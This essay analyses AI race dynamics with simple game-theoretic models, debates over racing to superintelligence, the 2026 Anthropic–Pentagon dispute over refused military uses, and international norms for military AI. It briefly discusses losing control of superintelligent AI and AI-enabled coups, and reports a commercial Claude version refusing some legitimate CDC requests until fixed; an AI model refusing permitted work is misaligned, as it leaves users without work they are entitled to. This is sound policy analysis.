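Suppose Arden's capability is 1.2, Brask's is 0.9, and both know this. Arden would like to be completely safe, but if it takes too many precautions, Brask can win by taking fewer. When Arden chooses safety level s, Brask has to go just below s − 0.3 to win, and its expected payoff is then about s − 0.3. If it lets Arden win, it can expect s(1 − e). Brask has no reason to cut corners as long as

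s − 0.3 ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ 0.3/e.

Arden therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the result is higher than that.

| Arden's lead | Enmity | Arden's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, halving Arden's lead raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent. This supports Aschenbrenner, since a slowdown that used up the lead would leave less room for precautions later. But Arden can also go too fast. With a lead of 0.3, it wins at any safety level up to 0.6, so choosing 0.4 would make a disaster more likely without helping it win. Reducing enmity helps as much as extending the lead.

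More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two teams would then take full precautions, but with five teams the chance of disaster would be 60 percent.

Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 percent if each learns its own capability, and to 42 percent if each also learns the other's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a richer model and got a different result. In their model, states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. On balance, risk is lower when both sides' capabilities are public than when each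 side knows only its own. These conflicting results make it hard to say whether published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models make the competition safer.

### When the country that is behind gambles

The 2013 model has a single round, and someone always finishes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Waiting makes the technology safer to use later, but the rival may deploy first.

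A simplified, one-time version of the laggard's choice shows why the size of the gap matters. In this example, winning counts as 0, a disaster as −1 and losing as −e, and Brask is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys a half-understood system now, it has a 15 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 75 percent chance of losing.

When enmity is 0.6, Brask deploys, because waiting is worth −0.6 to it and deploying is worth −0.55. When enmity is 0.3, it waits, because waiting is worth −0.3 and deploying is worth −0.325. Even when enmity is 0.6, Brask waits if it is so far behind that deploying gives it only a 2 percent chance of winning.

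A large lead therefore leaves room for safety when the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners, or doesn't much mind losing. The most dangerous laggard is one that could win that way and is desperate not to lose. Stafford and his coauthors found that the risk can fall if such a state catches up, because it can then compete with a version of the technology it understands. The leader may also deploy too early, hoping to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. An American slowdown that let China catch up could make a disaster more or less likely, depending on how much China fears losing.

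Safety research can backfire in the same way. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and a discovery cuts the risk of disaster from 10 to 5 percent without changing Brask's chance of winning. Deploying is now worth −0.29, so Brask deploys instead of holding back, and the risk of disaster from its choice rises from zero to 5 percent. Rendall and colleagues propose that the United States share its alignment research with rivals, as it shared information about locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Sharing could have the same effect, but this is less likely when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard would have deployed anyway.

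*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. In the experiment, 172 pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, but found no difference.

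In a later, unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They were also more likely to choose it when they were behind, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. If governments react similarly, visible American caution might encourage Chinese caution. But players in this game risked only their own winnings and didn't have to answer to a parliament or military leaders.

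### How much is winning worth?

Critics of racing mostly accept that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, but argue that this makes racing unwise. The dispute is largely about the payoffs in a game like the stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals in a race to superintelligence would both prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume, then assign racing a lower payoff.

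| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman, in the order that fits their argument | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than an 11 percent chance of doing the same. With the revised numbers in the middle row, racing is better if there is any chance that the rival will race, and no worse if the rival is certain to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of the payoffs, and expect cooperation to bring further benefits. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint to 4, a state should hold back if its rival was more likely than not to do so.

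All three rows depend on how good it would be to race alone and win. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons for pessimism, the first being that America might lose. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals would keep up with even a successful project if foreign spies could steal its work, and might attack it before it finished if they couldn't.

The third danger, after losing the race and provoking a war, is losing control of the AI itself. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, because slower progress would give other countries time to catch up or interfere. But faster progress leaves less time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next.

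Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a better one replaces it. This partly answers the argument that safety research needs the most advanced models. Tests for dangerous behavior are also of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. And alignment doesn't deal with every danger, since a dictator could misuse an AI that did exactly as it was told.

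A dictator who took power using superintelligence might be American. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligent system would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. If the system were built quickly and in secret, Congress and the courts would have little time to prevent a coup. Aschenbrenner, in arguing for an American victory, assumes that the United States would still be a democracy afterward.

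These criticisms are strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring total victory. If AI is more like electricity, racing is less likely to provoke a war, but the reward for racing is also smaller. A lead would still have ordinary military value, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The criticisms also come from a small group, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall.

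### Would a rival use sabotage or war?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think mutual assured AI malfunction could prevent a race to superintelligence. A state would try covert sabotage first, then open cyberattacks, and would bomb its rival's data centers only as a last resort. If each side expected this, neither would have much reason to race. A slowdown would then be less risky for the United States, because it could stop a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence without staying ahead.

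Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would work for long. Developers would still have their ideas after sabotage wrecked a data center. As algorithms and chips improve, they may eventually be able to surpass today's best models without a giant data center. Better security could also stop spies and hackers, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might then bomb a building that it wrongly believed held a dangerous model. Deterrence also requires both sides to know roughly what would trigger an attack, and it is much harder to define a forbidden level of AI than to recognize a nuclear launch.

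*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes making American AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and preparing the military to counter whatever AI-enabled forces a rival fields. Under this strategy, the United States would neither try to win the race nor restrict AI. If the strategy worked, falling somewhat behind would be less dangerous.

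In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging the risk that a state would launch a preventive attack over AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work implies that this risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the RAND study in arguing that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the program.

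Powell's model of shifting power supports this doubt, but only if leaders expect the war to be very destructive. If they thought a limited strike would destroy only 10 percent of what the two sides were fighting over, striking would be worthwhile whenever it prevented a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning.

Katzke and Futerman worry about this kind of limited strike because a desperate government might persuade itself that the conflict would stay small. Data centers are already targets, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither of those countries has nuclear weapons, so attacking data centers in Virginia would be far riskier.

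Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might take this gamble if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They compare it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make such a crisis harder to contain. An American slowdown would give China less reason to attack, but if China then pulled far ahead, the United States might consider striking China.

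### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for racing is much weaker if China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes the story. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries and that anyone can download many leading models, which would be odd in an all-out race.

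China's official plans emphasize using AI. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. If Bessent is right that China ordered few H200 chips in 2026 because it wanted to build up its own chip industry, that decision also looks more like a long-term plan than a sprint.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the goal was superintelligence. Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount shows that at least one government adviser has little interest in slowing down. Chinese companies have also worked hard to smuggle chips and copy American models, although a company that only wanted to keep up would do this too.

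China could run a secret state AI program, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, and Chinese officials have as much reason to play down China's ambitions as American companies have to exaggerate them. But training a leading model now takes huge data centers, which satellites can see. China is also short of chips, so a secret project to overtake the United States would probably have to take chips from companies that would notice.

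On current evidence, China looks like a determined follower whose government cares more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence first. This makes a sudden Chinese surge after an American slowdown less likely, though still possible, especially while chips are scarce and Chinese labs rely partly on copying. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one. An American pause could have a similar effect if Chinese leaders saw a chance to win.

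### A stop, a slower pace or a shared pause

The arguments for racing are most convincing against a complete American stop. China could then overtake the United States just by continuing its own development, though it would progress more slowly without new American models to copy. Critics of racing answer this point less fully than they first seem to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race.

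Katzke and Futerman even give an example in which a state that cares only about its own survival should build superintelligence. The state sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the technology if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that a rival will build it, with equally terrible results, if it doesn't. The state should hold back if doing so would reduce the rival's chance of building superintelligence to less than 10 percent. A unilateral stop might do this by removing the rival's fear, but it might also give the rival an easy victory.

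Slowing down is easier to defend if the United States keeps its lead. Aschenbrenner's argument supports this, because a lead helps safety only if the country that holds it eventually gives up part of it to slow down. The arguments about loss of control also support it, since researchers would have more time with each generation of models. Slowing down would do less to avert a preventive attack, because a rival that fears superintelligence will still fear it if it arrives a year later.

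How long the United States could slow down and still stay ahead depends on how much China slows too. If Arden works at 75 percent of its old speed and Brask falls to 85 percent because it has less to copy, a seven-month lead lasts 70 months. ChinaTalk's case for slowing down rests partly on China slowing in this way. The 70-month figure would be far too optimistic if Brask found its own way to use AI to speed up AI research, or if Arden discovered Brask's progress late.

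The critics mainly propose a shared pause, which answers the objection that a rival would carry on, provided the rival really pauses too. But a rival might cheat, and it would have more reason to if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, which a RAND study found it could be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think states could tolerate imperfect checks on compliance because they would gain so much more from mutual restraint than from a race.

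The country that is behind may also want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When technological leadership is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. It also requires the leader to give away part of its advantage. Trump rejected that idea in September, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

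## What happens when a company refuses military AI work?

The American military buys its most capable AI models from private companies, and some of those companies have refused part of the work. Whether a refusal weakens the country depends mostly on how soon, if at all, another supplier can do the same job.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven as a subcontractor in September 2017. Its engineers adapted image-recognition software to spot vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video, because the military was recording far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google said the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

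The press revealed the contract in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

Maven continued without Google. The startup Clarifai was already working on it, and by the end of 2019 the press had reported that Anduril, a weapons startup, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, were working on it too. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of the project.

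There seems to be no public estimate of how much Google's exit delayed Project Maven. Google kept working on it for nine months after announcing that it would leave, which gave the Pentagon time to find replacements. Maven software was helping to pick targets for air strikes by early 2024, but we can't tell whether it would have done so sooner with Google's engineers.

Google's refusal didn't last either. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge against weapons work, which was less than seven years old and which no law or contract required it to keep. That month two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI. By July the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

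### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Maven Smart System later began using Anthropic's Claude. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company had supplied the military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company on the military's classified networks.

Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to keep most of its military work. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon had worked under these limits for about two years and given the company a top-secret clearance.

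The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

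Anthropic said it prohibited the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable and would endanger both troops and civilians. It said it prohibited mass surveillance because this would violate Americans' rights and because existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the military. These threats conflicted, because if the Pentagon needed Claude enough to compel Anthropic to supply it, excluding the company would make no sense.

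Two days later, Amodei refused publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he also stressed how strongly he believed in using AI to defend democracies. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

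The formal orders were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a March 6 memo that gave military units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had the same deadline, but only for their Pentagon work. The memo allowed exemptions for critical missions with "no viable alternative". The talks had not quite ended. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

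Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| Measure | Whom it covered | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it in March and ruled against most of the agencies in August |
| Hegseth's announcement of February 27 | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
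| Designation under a defense procurement law | Suppliers of the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | A Washington appeals court left it in force in April and upheld it in September |

After Lin's March decision, the administration removed the risk labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the designation under the 2018 law remained, and the Pentagon kept replacing Claude. Contractors therefore spent the summer with one set of orders blocked by a court and another still in force.

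In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, but that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 the appeals court ruled two to one for the government under the 2018 law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

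A Pentagon spokesperson then told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argued that the court would probably agree. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that until Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude for government work risk breaching their contracts.

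### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

The Pentagon's argument is about democracy as well as convenience. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can stop a government that breaks them, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, commanders would have to check each company's policies before using a weapon that the law allows. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes essential to the military and then keeps control over lawful uses.

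Michael gave the example of a December meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic also had no technical means to shut down or change Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new model before installing it.

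The appeals court was more worried about the next model, because a company can train a model to refuse a task and users might discover the refusal only when they need the answer. This had already happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic fixed the problem. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier, including those that sign an "all lawful uses" clause.

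Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to say what its product could safely do and to decline to sell it for anything else. That claim is most persuasive for autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. On surveillance, the company was judging a question of rights, on which it has no special expertise. But a seller doesn't need expertise to turn down a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

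The Pentagon also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's terms didn't prevent the military from doing anything it wanted to do at the time. The company said they had not affected a single mission. The Pentagon was defending its freedom to decide later, when the law, the technology or its own policy on autonomous weapons might have changed.

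These two positions can coexist as long as the government can find another supplier, because it can then insist on its terms and the company can refuse them. If the military can't replace the company, one side has to give in.

### What did it cost to replace Claude?

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven had moved "months ago", and he expected to finish the rest by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline, which had passed about a week before he spoke. Replacing the only leading model on its classified networks in a little over six months was still fast for a military that often takes years to field software.

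The military kept using Claude while it looked for alternatives. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* describes how the Maven Smart System, with Claude as one of its models, supported more than 2,000 reported strikes on Iran in four days, beginning in late February. The ban was at most days old at the time. In early March, Amodei (2026) promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took. If Anthropic had cut off access during the war, the Pentagon could have lost a tool it was using every day.

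The government's ban on Anthropic's AI hurt some contractors. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it relied on no single AI supplier, according to Newsmax's *Defense Contractors, Like Lockheed, Removing Anthropic's AI After Trump Ban* (2026). But trade associations told Lin's court that the ban had led to canceled contracts, disrupted work and forced companies to redesign products. A quiet decision not to renew one contract would have caused much less trouble.

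It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, which gave him a reason to praise the replacements, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, where users couldn't build AI agents or connect the models to their email. If that is right, fixing the platform could help the Pentagon more than choosing a better model.

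The strongest evidence that Claude was hard to replace concerns hacking. In April, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. The National Security Agency (NSA) soon began deploying it, according to news reports that Lin cites. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May, government lawyers defended the ban in court while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was starting to use the model for cyberattacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic staff there to help.

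The NSA is part of the Pentagon. When Anthropic had a much better tool for an urgent job, the government apparently found a way to use it despite the ban. Anthropic was willing to sell the tool for that purpose, so the military didn't have to go without it, but the case suggests how badly a refusal to sell such a tool could hurt the military.

The effects on recruitment are mostly unknown. Google's experience shows that military contracts can lead employees to quit, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in 2026. But a 2020 survey of 160 American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban made engineers more or less willing to do this work.

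### When can another supplier fill the gap?

Suppose that each capable supplier has an even chance of refusing some use of its model, and that each decides independently. With one supplier, the military has a 50 percent chance of having no model for that use. With four, the number that had signed agreements by July 2025, the chance that all of them refuse is about 6 percent. Michael drew the same lesson when he called it a mistake to have relied on one model. By adding suppliers, the Pentagon has made it less likely that the next refusal will leave it without a model it can use.

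Companies don't decide independently, though, because their engineers know one another, read the same research and sometimes sign the same letters. OpenAI took over work from Anthropic, but by July its published principles also barred the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The Pentagon therefore replaced Claude mainly for work that Anthropic had been willing to do, such as intelligence analysis and planning. The public record doesn't show whether any supplier has taken on the two uses that Anthropic refused.

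The quality of the substitute matters as much as the number of suppliers. Suppose Arden's best AI company is seven months ahead of Brask's and stops working with Arden's military. If the next-best company is one month behind it, Arden's military still has a six-month lead. If the only company willing to help is nine months behind, Arden's military has a worse model than Brask's, even though Arden still has the best AI company. A refusal could also matter more for hacking, where a single company may briefly be far ahead, than for summarizing reports.

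No public evidence shows that a rival gained from either refusal. In 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the top American military officer, told the Senate that Google's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military, but Google could have done that work while staying in Maven. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI.

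The lack of evidence of harm is only mildly reassuring. The Pentagon wants to show that it can manage without Anthropic, and Anthropic wants to show that its limits do no harm, so neither has much reason to publicize a loss. A rival that had benefited would probably keep quiet too. Still, Claude stayed in service until replacements were ready for most of the work, which left China or Iran little time to exploit a gap.

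## Does leading in military AI let a state shape the rules for it?

The Pentagon can set terms for its suppliers because it writes the contracts, but nobody has that power over states. A rule for military AI spreads only if governments persuade, imitate or bargain with one another. People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI often assume that the country with the best technology will have the most influence over the rules.

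### How norms spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. First, a few campaigners and governments try to persuade other states to adopt it. Once enough states agree, the norm "cascades", and more governments join, partly because they would look bad if they stayed out. Finally, the norm becomes so ordinary that officials follow it without much debate.

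Drawing on earlier research, they wrote that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters. Some are "critical", meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For a ban on land mines, only countries that made or used mines could be critical.

The land mine ban spread without the support of the world's strongest military power. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty in Ottawa that December, after a campaign led by Canada and private groups. The United States refused to sign, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines over the next quarter century. The norm has held less well among states that face a direct threat. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they border Russia, which had never joined it.

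### Capability, example and diplomatic work

Suppose Arden builds the best robot boats in the world, and other states want rules for them. Arden's capability gives it some influence, because rules that didn't include Arden would leave the best boats unregulated and because it has something to trade. It can also limit its own boats and hope other navies do the same. Or its diplomats can draft texts, hold meetings and win over doubtful governments.

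To see which of these matters most, imagine that Arden walks out of the talks but keeps its boats.

| Main source of influence | What should happen when Arden leaves |
|---|---|
| Capability | The talks stall or lose support, and other states wait for Arden or accept its terms. |
| Example | Little changes while Arden keeps its own limits. If it drops them, others do too. |
| Diplomatic work | Arden's proposals lose ground, and whoever takes over the work gains influence. |

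In 2023 the United States had all three kinds of influence, so its success that year can't show which one mattered. From 2025 it still led in AI but did much less of the diplomatic work, so comparing the two periods gives a rough test.

### The American directive and declaration

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, one of the world's first public policies on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban them, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the need is urgent.

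The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, adding its ethical principles for AI but leaving the core policy unchanged. The revised version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it. The Pentagon must tell Congress if it changes the directive, but it doesn't need Congress's permission.

The directive's language influenced the international talks. Many states and campaigners preferred the phrase "meaningful human control", which American officials resisted. By 2025 the draft text under negotiation in Geneva combined judgment and control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American example may have influenced this wording, but American diplomats had also spent about a decade arguing for the word "judgment".

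In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It isn't legally binding. It asks militaries to test their AI systems, train the people who use them, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, and be able to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. American diplomats revised the text with other governments, and by that November more than 40 had endorsed it. In November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, including Britain, Japan and South Korea but not China, Russia or India.

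The Political Declaration is the clearest case of the United States shaping a norm for military AI. But the country had led in AI for years without producing anything like it, and the endorsements came after months of diplomatic work. The 58 endorsing states make up 30 percent of the UN's membership, slightly below the level at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm cascade. The list of endorsers does not seem to have grown since the Biden administration left office.

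The February draft also included a clause that humans should stay in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States removed that clause before other states endorsed the declaration, but almost the same words appeared in a document from a September 2024 summit in South Korea.

### Votes at the United Nations

Austria is far behind the leading states in AI, but it has led a series of UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, the second set up consultations in New York, and the third urged negotiators in Geneva to finish their draft.

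| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

When the United States switched to voting no in 2025, the resolution had a net loss of only two supporters, including the United States itself. Israel, which had abstained in 2023, also voted no. If other governments had been following the American example, or had thought the effort pointless without the leader in military AI, support should have fallen much further.

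A government gives up very little by voting for a resolution, though, and none of these was binding. Support for them easily passed the one-third mark but did not include critical states. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the 2025 resolution, and China abstained. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that those four countries accounted for about 55 percent of the world's military spending in 2024.

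The assembly's disarmament committee approved a stronger resolution in October 2026, this time calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Red Cross counted 163 states supporting it, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Why the Geneva talks moved so slowly

Most of the detailed negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument in time for a review conference in November 2026.

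António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

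The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, although the new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument.

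Washington got much of what it wanted in Geneva, but its lead in AI doesn't explain this well. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia is well behind the United States and China in AI, yet its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of several formal sessions, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Disputes over procedure also stopped the conference from reviewing how well members were implementing the existing convention.

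Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as the land mine campaigners did in 1997. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this. Negotiating elsewhere would get around the American and Russian vetoes, but the resulting treaty would probably not include the countries most able to build the weapons.

### Three summits, with fewer signatures at the last

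The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which produced a voluntary document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the support for these documents.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
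| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| States endorsing | More than 50 | More than 60 | 35 at first |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

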